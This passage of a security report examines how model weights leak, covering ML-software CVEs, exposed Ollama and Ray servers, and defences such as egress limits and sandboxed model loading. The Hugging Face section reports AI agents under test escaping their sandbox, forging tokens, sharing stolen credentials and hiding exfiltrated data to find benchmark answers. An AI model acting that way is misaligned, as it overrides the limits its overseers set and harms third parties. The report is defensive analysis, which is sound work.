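Denial of service was the most common type of flaw, with 951 occurrences. These flaws crash or stall a program, which is a nuisance for the owner but doesn't give anyone the model's weights. The count is more useful for showing how much risk projects inherit from other people's software. About 18 of the 91 affected products accounted for 673 of the 834 validated CVEs, so a team can remove many known flaws by keeping a few large dependencies up to date.

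The choice of projects has a large effect on such figures. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) used a similar search and found 196 CVEs in the issues of 11 projects, or about 18 per project, compared with fewer than ten per project in the 2025 study. The later study covered many more projects, and presumably many of them had only a few CVEs each, so the lower average doesn't show that the software became safer.

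JFrog reported that its own researchers had found 22 flaws in 15 projects after a few months' work. This is good evidence that a skilled team can find flaws in this kind of software quickly. But JFrog doesn't report how many projects it examined without finding anything, so the count can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are.

JFrog also compared MLflow with Jenkins, a well-established program for building and testing code. Over two years, MLflow had 15 critical CVEs and Jenkins had two. JFrog attributes the difference to machine learning software being less mature, which is plausible, since MLflow had no login until 2023. But CVE counts also depend on how hard people look for flaws, and people who report flaws in MLflow can earn bounties. Each new way around an old fix may also receive its own CVE, so the 15 CVEs may represent fewer than 15 separate mistakes.

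Huntr, the bounty site where one of MLflow's bypasses first appeared, specialises in AI software. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) used three public databases to collect 2,888 distinct vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source components listed on the site. Five researchers reviewed the records by hand and found 41 flaws (1.4%) that an attacker could exploit only by involving a language model, for example by getting it to write a harmful database command.

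Another 75 flaws were in systems built around language models, but attackers could exploit them without the model doing anything. Path traversal was among the most common types in this group, as it was in conventional software. The study found that most of the recorded flaws in these components are of kinds that existed long before language models. It can't show how much bounties increase the number of reports, because it didn't compare components with and without bounties.

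Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, came to a similar conclusion from 295 GitHub security advisories that mentioned language models or related tools. GitHub published them between January 2025 and January 2026. The advisories used 99 CWE types, and the ten most common were:

| Weakness type | Times used | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
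| Code injection (CWE-94) | 24 | Run code, and copy what the program can read |
| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 22 | Run code, and copy what the program can read |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 22 | Run commands, and copy what the program can read |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 19 | Run commands, and copy what the program can read |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 19 | Act through a logged-in user's browser |
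| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 18 | Read or overwrite files |
| Inefficient regular expressions (CWE-1333) | 14 | Slow or stall the program |
| Allocation of resources without limits (CWE-770) | 12 | Slow or stall the program |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) | 11 | Slow or stall the program |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 11 | Read or change a database |

In an injection flaw, a program treats an outsider's input as instructions. The four injection types other than cross-site scripting appear 76 times in the table, though some advisories may carry more than one label. The three types that only slow or stall a program, without leaking anything, appear 37 times.

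Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding weakness specific to language models. Their search terms were broad, and 35 of the 295 advisories concerned packages unrelated to language models.

Only two of the seven causes of model leaks, unchecked paths and unsafe deserialisation, are in the top ten. Missing authentication was more prominent in a sample of 100 advisories the researchers studied closely. Over-broad service identities are hard to find in GitHub's advisories, which describe software packages, because the worst examples were in hosted cloud services. The table is a good guide to the coding mistakes people report, but it doesn't reliably show which mistakes expose the most models.

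### ShadowMQ: one mistake in six projects

CVE counts can also include copies of one mistake as separate flaws. In November 2025, Oligo's *ShadowMQ* reported the same dangerous pattern in six projects for running language models.

A large model often runs as several processes, sometimes on different machines, that have to exchange messages. Many inference servers use the ZeroMQ library for this. Its Python version includes a convenient function that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. The affected projects used this kind of unpickling on network connections that required no authentication. Anyone who could reach such a connection could send a pickle with hidden code, and the server would run it.

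| Project | CVE | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Replaced the vulnerable engine with a newer default in May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added message authentication in May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a data format, in June 2025 |
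| SGLang | None listed | Incomplete fixes when Oligo published |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None listed | No fix when Oligo published |

The first four projects have four identifiers for essentially one mistake, and Oligo's list gives none for the two that still had the problem. Severity scores also vary. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) scores Meta's flaw at both 6.3 and 9.3, which would be medium on one scale and critical on the other.

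Meta and Modular removed the cause by switching to formats that don't let a message name a function to call. Nvidia's fix makes the server check that the sender has a secret key. This stops anyone without the key, but an intruder who steals it can still run code if the messages are still pickles.

Oligo demonstrated running code on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. It lists theft of model data as a possible consequence but doesn't report an actual theft. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so the total is not a count of vulnerable model servers.

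Some of the flaws spread because developers copied code between projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo blames the whole chain of flaws on copying, but its published evidence is weaker for the other projects. It found the flaw in Llama Stack first, which doesn't mean that Meta's developers wrote it first or that Nvidia's copied them. Teams could have made the same mistake independently, because ZeroMQ offers the function behind the flaw and, according to Oligo, documentation rarely warns about it.

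Flaws in copied code are harder to fix than flaws in a shared library. When projects share a library, its maintainers can fix a flaw once, and each project gets the fix when it updates. A project that has copied a file has to find and fix the flaw in its own copy. Its security scanner may miss the flaw, because a CVE for vLLM lists vLLM as the affected product, not every project that has reused its code.

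The developers were competing on speed, and borrowing a fast design from another project is normal in open-source software, so Oligo doesn't think they were careless. Oligo adds that code-generating tools such as ChatGPT repeat common examples, even unsafe ones. Its report gives no evidence that such a tool wrote any of the vulnerable code.

### Ray and the trusted network

The developers of these inference servers presumably expected only their own processes to send messages over ZeroMQ. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, has defended a similar assumption since 2023.

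By default, Ray doesn't check who submits a job, so anyone who can reach its job submission function can run any code on the cluster (CVE-2023-48022). If an insurer uses Ray to fine-tune a model on its case files, that code could read the files, the checkpoints and the finished adapter.

Two days after this CVE appeared, Anyscale said in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had fixed four of the five problems researchers had recently reported. It called the problems "bugs rather than vulnerabilities" because of what Ray is designed to do. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) marks the entry as disputed and records Anyscale's argument that a report about strangers reaching Ray is irrelevant because Ray's documentation says it is only for strictly controlled networks.

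This argument has some merit. Ray exists to run users' code, so the ability to run code can't be a flaw in itself. A login would not limit what a legitimate user could do, and the company running the cluster has to protect its network anyway.

Ray 2.52.0 added token authentication but left it off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treats this default as a new vulnerability, CVE-2025-34351, and scores it at 9.3. Critics argue that many administrators never change a default, so an optional login leaves them exposed.

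The CVE Program rejected the new identifier. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) gives two reasons: the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model, and the entry conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. The second reason is sound, because one problem doesn't need two identifiers. But under the first, a vendor could avoid a CVE for an unsafe default by documenting it as part of the design. Wiz's *CVE-2025-34351* says the underlying concern "remains real and documented" despite the rejection.

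A later flaw exposed a weakness in Anyscale's argument. Anyscale's *Ray CVE-2025-62593 KEV* discusses an attack through a developer's web browser. (KEV is CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.) If the developer opens a malicious web page, its script can use DNS rebinding, which changes the address behind the page's domain name so that the browser sends requests to Ray on her own machine. The network's outer defences don't block these requests because they come from her browser, which is already inside the trusted network.

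Token authentication blocks this attack because the script can't read or guess the token. Anyscale now recommends it for development as well as production, but still expects users to keep Ray inside a trusted network. VulnCheck reported that the company planned to enable tokens by default. OSV's entry, last changed in August 2026, still describes them as optional, so the default has probably not changed.

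Anyscale's original position was reasonable for a tool that ran only on closed clusters. It is much harder to defend now that Ray has a working login, Anyscale advises people to use it, and attackers have broken into real Ray clusters.

The dispute and the way databases have classified the problem both make it harder to count. OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023) lists the original flaw under CWE-829, which covers including functions from an untrusted source, and CWE-918, server-side request forgery. A researcher searching by the CWE type for missing authentication would therefore miss one of the best-known examples.

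### Fixes without warnings

Ollama's maintainers had a fix for Bleeding Llama 23 days after Cyera reported it, but the CVE entry didn't appear until 1 May 2026, 65 days after the fix.

Cyera blames this partly on Ollama. On the day the maintainers shared the fix, they asked the researcher to request a CVE identifier independently. The researcher suggested using GitHub Security Advisories instead, which would be faster than going through MITRE, and warned that users wouldn't know the update was urgent unless Ollama labelled it as a security fix. Cyera's timeline records no reply. At least one date in the timeline is wrong, because it lists another message to Ollama on 29 February 2026, and 2026 wasn't a leap year.

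MITRE still hadn't decided 55 days after Cyera applied for an identifier, whereas Echo assigned one in two days. MITRE itself took only two days in June 2024, when Oligo requested identifiers for four Ollama flaws. Cyera gives no reason for the delay in 2026.

The delay matters because many companies decide what to update by comparing their software with CVE lists. If the insurer had done this, its scanner would probably not have flagged its Ollama server until late April, when CERT/CC published a warning about what may be the same flaw.

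Briefly delaying the announcement of a fix can protect people who update automatically, because attackers can act within hours of an announcement, as they did with LMDeploy. But the corrected code also reveals the flaw, so the delay protects users less as time passes, and 65 days is far too long.

Researchers can also add delays. Ollama's maintainers fixed the 2024 denial-of-service flaws on 9 June, and MITRE issued the CVE identifiers on 28 June, but Oligo didn't publish its advisory until 30 October, although its 90-day disclosure period had ended on 16 August.

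Vulnerability databases can be slow too. OSV's record of the Ray flaw shows that GitHub published its advisory in November 2023 and reviewed it on 30 September 2025, 22 months later. GitHub's automatic alerts rely on reviewed advisories, so if this was the first review, Ray's users would have received no alert from GitHub before then. Shifat and colleagues cite earlier research that found delays in GitHub's review process.

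Ollama's 23-day fix was quick for open-source software. Shifat and colleagues also cite a study of 698 Python packages in which vulnerabilities often went undiscovered for more than three years, and more than half had no fix when they became public.

Publishing a fix doesn't guarantee that developers of other projects will learn from it. Meta removed the dangerous ZeroMQ code from Llama Stack in October 2024. The maintainers of vLLM and TensorRT-LLM didn't fix the same mistake until seven months later, after Oligo had searched their code for it.

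## How much is exposed, and have models been stolen this way?

Internet scans can estimate how many model servers strangers can reach, but they reveal much less about whether those servers hold a model worth copying. Even the number of reachable servers is uncertain, since two counts of Ollama servers differ by more than 100,000.

Cyera published the higher figure, about 300,000 exposed servers, with its Bleeding Llama research in May 2026. Its advisory doesn't explain how or when anyone counted them. It recommends that companies look for their own exposed servers with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, so the figure may come from a similar search.

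The lower count has a published method. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes 293 days of scanning by the research team of the security firm SentinelOne, together with Censys, a company that maps the internet. A scanner contacts a huge number of addresses and records which ones reply the way Ollama does. According to The Hacker News (2026), which reported the results in January 2026, a little over 30% of the servers were in China. Many servers appeared only briefly:

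| Group | Hosts | Share of all hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Every host that replied at least once | 175,108 | 100% |
| Replied exactly once | about 63,000 | 36% |
| Replied more than 100 times | about 23,000 | 13% |
| Online 87% of the time on average, and running models | about 5,000 | 3% |

The 175,108 hosts are a total for the whole period, and far fewer were reachable on any one day. The scans made 7.23 million observations, about 76% of them from hosts that replied more than 100 times. Those hosts averaged roughly 240 observations each, which would fit a scan that ran about once a day. If so, strangers could reach about 25,000 hosts on an average day. Home internet connections also sometimes change address, so the scans may have counted some computers more than once.

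Cyera's figure could be a similar running total or a snapshot from a later date. Without knowing how Cyera counted, we can't reconcile the two figures. The count of 23,000 persistent hosts is probably the most useful for judging the risk, because attackers are most likely to find servers that stay online.

### What the reachable servers hold

Anyone who can reach one of these servers can usually make it push its models to another machine, but most of those models are free to download, so a thief gains nothing by stealing them. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every measure SentinelLABS used, and their developers publish the weights.

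Attackers can also run their own requests on such a server at the owner's expense. Over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model run functions or contact other software, and some of that software may hold company data.

The scan could easily have missed private models, because a fine-tuned Llama still belongs to the Llama family. If the insurer had combined its adapter with a Llama model and served the result with Ollama, the scan would probably have counted it as a public model. If one in a hundred of the persistent hosts held a private model, about 230 hosts would be at risk, but the published figures don't give the real share.

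Any private models on these hosts would be quick to copy. SentinelLABS found that 72% of the formats it recorded, compressed or uncompressed, used 4 bits per parameter. At that precision, a thief with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could copy the insurer's model in about 28 seconds.

A company's private model is also more likely to be on a rented cloud server than on a home computer. SentinelLABS found 32% of the hosts at the largest cloud providers and another 32% on telecom and home networks. It couldn't classify 16% of them, so it often couldn't tell who owned a server.

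The scan did confirm that some servers revealed their system prompts to anyone who asked. SentinelLABS found at least 201 with standard prompts that removed a model's safety restrictions. A company's system prompt may contain business rules it would prefer to keep private, but leaking it does not expose the model's weights.

### Leaked tokens and the models they open

An attacker with a valid access token can copy a private model from a well-protected service without finding a bug. For its *Exposure Report*, Wiz looked for tokens and other secrets that the 50 leading private AI companies on a Forbes list had accidentally published on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code. Wiz excluded the few companies with no GitHub presence and found working secrets from 65% of the rest.

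Ordinary searches cover a company's current public code. Wiz also searched old versions of the code, deleted copies of repositories, the logs of automated builds and the personal accounts of employees. One company had leaked a secret even though it had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) quotes the researchers' warning that fast development can outpace a company's security controls.

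At one company, which Wiz doesn't name, a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz also found that several employees' Weights & Biases keys exposed the training data for many of the company's private models. This is better evidence about private models than any count of servers, because Wiz established what the secrets gave access to.

The 65% is harder to interpret. Wiz doesn't give the total number of secrets it found, and a company counts towards the percentage whether it leaked one minor key or the key to all its models. The study shows that AI companies often leak secrets, but it can't show how many models were at risk. It also doesn't report that anyone used the token to copy the 1,000 models.

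Almost half of Wiz's warnings to the owners either failed to reach the company or received no reply. A token deleted from GitHub still works until its owner cancels it, so anyone who has already found it can keep using it.

### Ray clusters: access without a known theft

Attackers have already broken into many machines that train and run models. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, dates the first campaign against Ray from September 2023 to March 2024. The victims included organisations in education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals. The attackers used Ray's unauthenticated job submission function, which Anyscale says is safe on a closed network. According to The Record, the dispute over its safety kept the flaw out of several vulnerability databases, so many security teams didn't know they were at risk.

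HITB's *Thousands of servers hacked in ongoing attack targeting Ray AI framework* reports that the attackers:

- tampered with AI models
- stole credentials for internal networks and databases
- obtained tokens for accounts at OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Azure
- installed programs that mine cryptocurrency.

HITB refers to thousands of servers, while VentureBeat describes thousands of companies whose AI workloads attackers could exploit. These claims are very different because one company may run hundreds of servers, and neither figure is a count of stolen models.

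R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* summarises the harm as stolen credentials, remote control of servers and corrupted models. It doesn't mention stolen models, although somebody who can alter a model's file can normally copy it too. Like the token Wiz found, the Hugging Face tokens could also have opened private models stored elsewhere. Attackers could therefore have stolen models, probably easily on some of these machines, but the accounts don't say that they did.

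In November 2025, Oligo Security reported a second campaign, in which attackers hijacked Ray clusters and used them as a botnet that spread by attacking more clusters. *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* (Underhill, 2025) reports that the attackers distributed region-specific malware through repositories on GitLab, a code-hosting site, and cites the researchers' figure of more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers. Like the Ollama counts, this figure doesn't show how many servers hold valuable models, since a reachable Ray server might hold a valuable checkpoint or a student's coursework.

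A summary of Oligo's talk at OWASP Global AppSec EU, a security conference, describes attackers who mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors and removed rival miners from the machines. They used a language model to write some of their malicious code, and were building tools to flood other sites with traffic and to copy data out. A tool for copying data makes theft more plausible, but only a record of what left the machines could confirm it.

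Cryptocurrency mining may explain why the attackers had little need for the models. Mining on a hijacked graphics processor earns money immediately, while profiting from a stolen model requires a buyer or someone who knows how to use it. The same attackers could still steal models as well, or sell their access to someone else.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores private models for many companies, so an intruder there could steal far more than from a single Ray cluster. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an agent finds and exploits software flaws. The agents had escaped their isolated test environment and were searching for the benchmark's answers.

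Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had broken in. The company said that a malicious dataset had run code on one of its dataset-processing machines. The intruders had then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. They had accessed some internal datasets, and Hugging Face was still checking whether they had reached customers' data.

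The company also said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. That was important to people who download models from the site, but it didn't show whether anyone had stolen a private model, since a thief has no reason to alter the original and anyone can already copy the public ones.

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline eleven days later. According to its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents used the dataset-processing system in two ways. One malicious dataset made a server read its own local files, which contained secrets and access tokens. Another contained a template (text with blanks for a program to fill in) that ran the agents' code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) adds that the system checked the remote addresses a dataset could name,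 but not the paths to files on its own disk. MLflow's handling of paths had similar flaws.

According to the timeline, the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which seemed to hold challenges and solutions for ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. No other "customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces, or packages were affected". (Spaces are apps hosted on the site.) The agents had also read an internal database, but noze reports that network records ruled out bulk extraction.

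OpenAI's technical report, from August, gives more detail about what the agents took. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read rows from private datasets and copied two private CyberGym files:

| File | Size | How the agents got it out |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark archive | 16 MB | They encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public Hugging Face dataset |
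| A file in a user's account | 731 MB | They downloaded it with a token forged from Hugging Face's own signing material |

The intrusion is therefore a confirmed theft of private code, data and credentials. OpenAI names no stolen weights in its account, and Hugging Face doesn't mention private models separately in its summary. "Customer-facing models" probably includes private models, since customers use them, but the phrase is imprecise.

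The forged token suggests that the agents could have accessed private models. They used it to get a private file from somebody's account, and a private model in the same account may have had no better protection. The larger file was also about 87 times the size of the insurer's 8.4 MB adapter. Ruling out bulk extraction is good evidence that nobody copied terabytes of weights, but copying an adapter that small would hardly count as bulk extraction.

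I think the most likely explanation is that the agents could have copied some private models but were looking for benchmark solutions instead. The customer files that both companies describe fit that aim. An intruder looking for model weights might have used the same access to copy them.

Both detailed accounts come from companies involved in the incident. In July, noze pointed out that no independent party had confirmed the forensic findings. OpenAI has since said it brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

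Leaked tokens played a part in this incident too. On 10 July, one agent found credentials belonging to 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, checked that they allowed changes to the platform, and shared them with other agents. The owners' mistake was similar to those Wiz had found on GitHub, but this time somebody used the tokens.

### Confirmed thefts of weights

A much earlier case comes closer to a confirmed theft of weights through a breach. In October 2022 NovelAI, a company that sells AI tools for writing stories and drawing pictures, announced that intruders had broken into its GitHub and secondary repositories. Its image model circulated on file-sharing networks. The announcement doesn't establish how the intruders got in. They might have used a stolen password or a leaked token, so the case isn't evidence that a flaw in machine learning software led to the theft.

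In the table below, a theft is "possible" if somebody had, or could have gained, access that might have let them copy private weights. Calling it "attempted" would require evidence that they tried to take a model.

| Case | Theft of weights | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Confirmed | Intruders broke into code repositories, but their way in is not established |
| LLaMA, 2023, and Mistral, 2024 | Confirmed leaks | Someone with authorised access passed on Mistral's model, and probably LLaMA too |
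| Ray clusters, 2023–24 and 2025 | Possible | Attackers controlled machines, stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency |
| Token found by Wiz, 2025 | Possible | It opened about 1,000 private models |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Possible | Malware stole cloud credentials |
| LMDeploy, April 2026 | No real model at risk | An attacker looked for credentials on a decoy server |
| MLflow webhooks, 2026 | Possible | Attackers sought cloud credentials |
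| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Possible | Agents took private code, benchmark data and credentials |

None of these cases is classified as "attempted", partly because an intruder's intent is hard to prove. An investigator would usually need a log that shows the intruder looking for the model's files or trying to download them.

The table leaves out flaws that researchers have only demonstrated, such as those in Weave, Triton and Vertex AI.

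### Why an owner may not notice

Cryptocurrency mining is relatively easy to spot because it slows the owner's work and raises the bill. An intruder who copies a checkpoint from the same cluster and leaves may do neither, so investigators are more likely to hear about miners, even if some other intruders took models.

A thief with a valid token can also look like an ordinary user. If somebody downloads the insurer's adapter with a data scientist's token, the registry records a download by that data scientist, who may have downloaded the same file dozens of times. On an Ollama server with no login, there is no account name to record, so the insurer would have to recognise an unfamiliar internet address or notice the unusual use of the push function.

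The Hugging Face intruders were much noisier than that. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that they took roughly 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing. Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts, but noze reports that nothing linked the alerts together during the attack. The agents also sent their commands and stolen data through reputable public websites, including Hugging Face itself, so the traffic didn't look suspicious.

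An ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had compressed and encrypted their data. The investigators found the rest after working out the encryption key. A company that kept no detailed logs, or deleted them after a week, might never have learned what the intruders took.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by agents in an earlier run of the benchmark, but its staff decided they didn't need to stop the run. OpenAI didn't find evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

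In the confirmed cases, the public had evidence of the loss because the weights appeared online. Someone who steals a model for private use has good reason not to publish it. If a competitor ran the insurer's stolen model on its own computers, the insurer would see no new files online and no extra queries to its server.

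## Which defences close which leaks?

A company may never find out that someone has copied its model, so it has to choose its defences without waiting for a theft. Each of the defences below stops some of the leaks described so far and does nothing about others:

| Defence | A leak it stops | A leak it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Login and private network | A stranger uses Ollama's push function | A user with an account exploits Weave's path traversal flaw |
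| Narrow service identity | A hijacked AI agent reads every storage bucket in a project | A hijacked inference server copies the model it has to load |
| Ownership check on storage | Vertex AI's SDK uploads a model to a stranger's bucket | An intruder in one deployment reads the models in others |
| Data-only format with size checks | A pickle runs hidden code, or a false element count exposes memory | Anyone who can read the file copies it |
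| Isolated loading | A malicious model reaches the registry | The model takes any keys stored in its container |
| Encryption of stored files | A thief copies a backup but not its key | A flaw in a program that decrypts the files hands them over |
| Confidential computing | A cloud administrator reads weights in memory | A bug in the protected program sends the weights out |

A login and a private network should come first, because they reduce the number of people who can try other attacks. They work best together. An attacker can get around a private network by making a machine inside it send requests, as with LMDeploy's picture loader and the browser attack on Ray, and can get past a login with a leaked token. Tokens that expire within hours help, because a token found in an old log no longer works.

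Service identities with narrow permissions limit the damage when those barriers fail. The insurer could give each inference server an account that can read only one model's folder, so an intruder on the claims server would get only the claims model. The account that Hadad took over on Vertex AI had much broader access. Its token had the widest scope Google Cloud offers and even gave access to the logs of the Google-owned tenant project, which named its clusters and other active deployments. An intruder could use those names to plan the next step.

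Google's two fixes for that attack, a random bucket name and an ownership check, also protect against different things. If the random name leaks, the ownership check still stops the upload from going to a stranger's bucket. With the check alone, an attacker could presumably still have claimed the predictable name and blocked the insurer's uploads.

The evidence for these basic measures is indirect but strong. Researchers showed that the attacks worked, and each defence removes a step that an attack needs. For example, an attacker can't use Bleeding Llama to collect stray memory if Ollama compares the sizes first. However, this reasoning applies only to known attacks, and MLflow's maintainers had to patch the same check many times.

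### Encryption and confidential computing

An inference server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who controls the machine can then usually read them from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. If the insurer rented a machine with suitable chips, it would work roughly like this:

1. The chip sets aside memory that the machine's operating system can't read.
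2. The chip signs a statement that identifies itself and the code it has loaded. This is called attestation.
3. The insurer's key server checks the statement and releases the model's key only to code the insurer has approved.
4. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them inside the protected memory.

This could have limited the damage at SAP AI Core, where Wiz gained administrator rights over a whole cluster, because those rights alone would not have let an attacker read a protected model's memory. It would not stop attackers from stealing models through Ollama's push function, because Ollama would be the approved code and would still send out a model when a stranger asked.

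The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still lists gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and chip makers' protections don't cover physical attacks. Current chips also can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data. Under a research design called Ascend-CC, the owner doesn't have to trust the main processor, but new hardware features take years to reach the market. The case for confidential computing therefore rests mainly on its design and on expert judgement.

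### Limiting outbound traffic

A company can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold its weights. Suppose the limit is 10 megabits per second. A 1 TB model is 8 trillion bits, so copying it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. Smaller artefacts leave much sooner:

| Artefact | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits | 1 TB | 9.3 days |
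| The insurer's full model at 16 bits | 14 GB | 3.1 hours |
| A large adapter | 100 MB | 80 seconds |
| The insurer's adapter | 8.4 MB | 6.7 seconds |
| An access token of 100 characters | 100 bytes | under a ten-thousandth of a second |

The limit is practical for large models because their answers are tiny compared with their weights. Ten megabits per second can carry about 200,000 words of plain text a second, enough for 4,000 people at 50 words a second each. But to make the 100 MB adapter take 9.3 days to transfer as well, the insurer would have to lower the limit to 1 kilobit per second, or about 20 words a second for all its users together.

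A thief can halve the time to 4.6 days by quantising the stolen model from 8 bits to 4. At 8 bits, a thief who uses only a tenth of the bandwidth to avoid attention needs 93 days. The bandwidth limit must also cover every route out of the machines, since a second, unlimited connection would let the thief bypass it.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices the theft. They acknowledge that this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. To save bandwidth, they suggest processing outputs before they leave, for example by removing the model's reasoning. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

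RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful way to prevent theft with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt that work. The arithmetic suggests that limits would work well for a text service with terabytes of weights, but would do little to protect adapters and would disrupt researchers who need to move large files every day.

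Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had deployed "preliminary" limits on outbound traffic as part of more than 100 security controls. The controls also included two-party authorisation, where a second person has to approve access to the weights, and a list of approved programs that staff computers may run. Two-party authorisation protects small files as well as large ones, because it doesn't depend on how long a copy takes. If the insurer required it for downloads from its registry, a thief with only one data scientist's token couldn't get the adapter.

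The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic said in its report on them that it might change them, or turn them off for a model that turned out not to need them. These are the company's own descriptions of what it has built, and they don't show how well it works.

### Watching what a model does

Limits on outbound traffic won't stop a malicious model file from stealing a password. Scanners read files to find malicious ones, but can miss an attack they don't recognise. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) instead ran each model and watched what it did to the computer.

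Models that use the same framework make similar system calls (requests to the operating system) when they load, for instance to read their own file and set aside memory. The tool RE-MOAT intercepts each call, works out what it would do, and compares it with a list of expected actions for that framework and stage. The list includes reading the model's file but not the user's SSH key.

The researchers built the lists by running 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checking each new kind of action by hand. They then tested RE-MOAT on 31 attacks designed to plant code where other programs would run it, send out a private file, reveal the victim's internet address or set up a remote login.

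| Flaw or technique | Framework | When the attack runs | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3660, CVE-2025-1550, CVE-2025-9905, CVE-2025-9906 and CVE-2025-49655 | Keras | Loading | 20 of 20 |
| CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-12058 | Keras | Loading | 2 of 2 |
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch | Use | 1 of 1 |
| TFSMLayer, a Keras feature that loads an outside model | Keras | Use | 4 of 4 |
| TensorAbuse, which misuses ordinary TensorFlow functions | TensorFlow | Use | 4 of 4 |

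The researchers used vulnerable versions or switched off protections so the attacks would work. They didn't write rules for particular flaws or change the lists afterwards, so the result suggests RE-MOAT can detect attacks nobody has seen before. But all 31 attacks did something conspicuous to the computer, which is what the tool looks for.

The researchers also downloaded 88,789 model files from Hugging Face and managed to analyse 77,974 of them during loading. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and a manual check confirmed that all were malicious. The number of malicious files it missed is unknown, because the researchers manually checked only the flagged files. They also left out files larger than 16 GiB and those that needed extra software.

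A smaller test used 334 models, which the researchers classified as 275 harmless and 59 malicious:

| Tool | Method | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches the file for known dangerous patterns | 35 | 5 |
| ModelTracer | Watches for a few suspicious actions | 1 | 17 |
| PickleBall | Allows only operations that the model's library needs | 73 | 0 |
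| Fickling | Allows only functions from trusted libraries | 117 | 0 |
| PyTorch, weights only | Allows only what is needed to load weights | 117 | 0 |
| RE-MOAT | Allows only expected actions | 0 | 0 |

RE-MOAT's perfect score depends partly on which models are counted as malicious. An earlier study had labelled 21 of the models counted here as harmless as malicious, and by its labels RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80, or 26.2%. Most of the 21 only print a message, which does no damage, so the new labels are reasonable. PyTorch's 117 false alarms are also less serious than they appear, because its "weights only" setting is designed to refuse files that contain more than weights.

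On a laptop, RE-MOAT took 0.1 to 2.3 seconds to set up, and its tracing added an average of up to about 3 seconds, depending on the framework and stage. An experienced analyst would need one or two working days to add another framework. These times are short for a company that checks a few dozen models a week.

RE-MOAT has no protection against a model that detects the test and does nothing suspicious until the test ends. The researchers knew of no model files that do this, but attackers have had little reason to make them so far. RE-MOAT also records suspicious actions without blocking them, so the insurer should run it on an isolated machine that holds no real keys. It would probably miss an attack like Bleeding Llama, because a program can read too far into its own memory without making a system call.

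### Making extraction harder

None of these measures stops someone from rebuilding a model from its answers. The owner can make the answers less informative, limit how many each customer gets, or look for suspicious patterns in the queries.

The insurer's claims model, with its weights of 2 and −1 and constant of 0.5, shows what less informative answers achieve:

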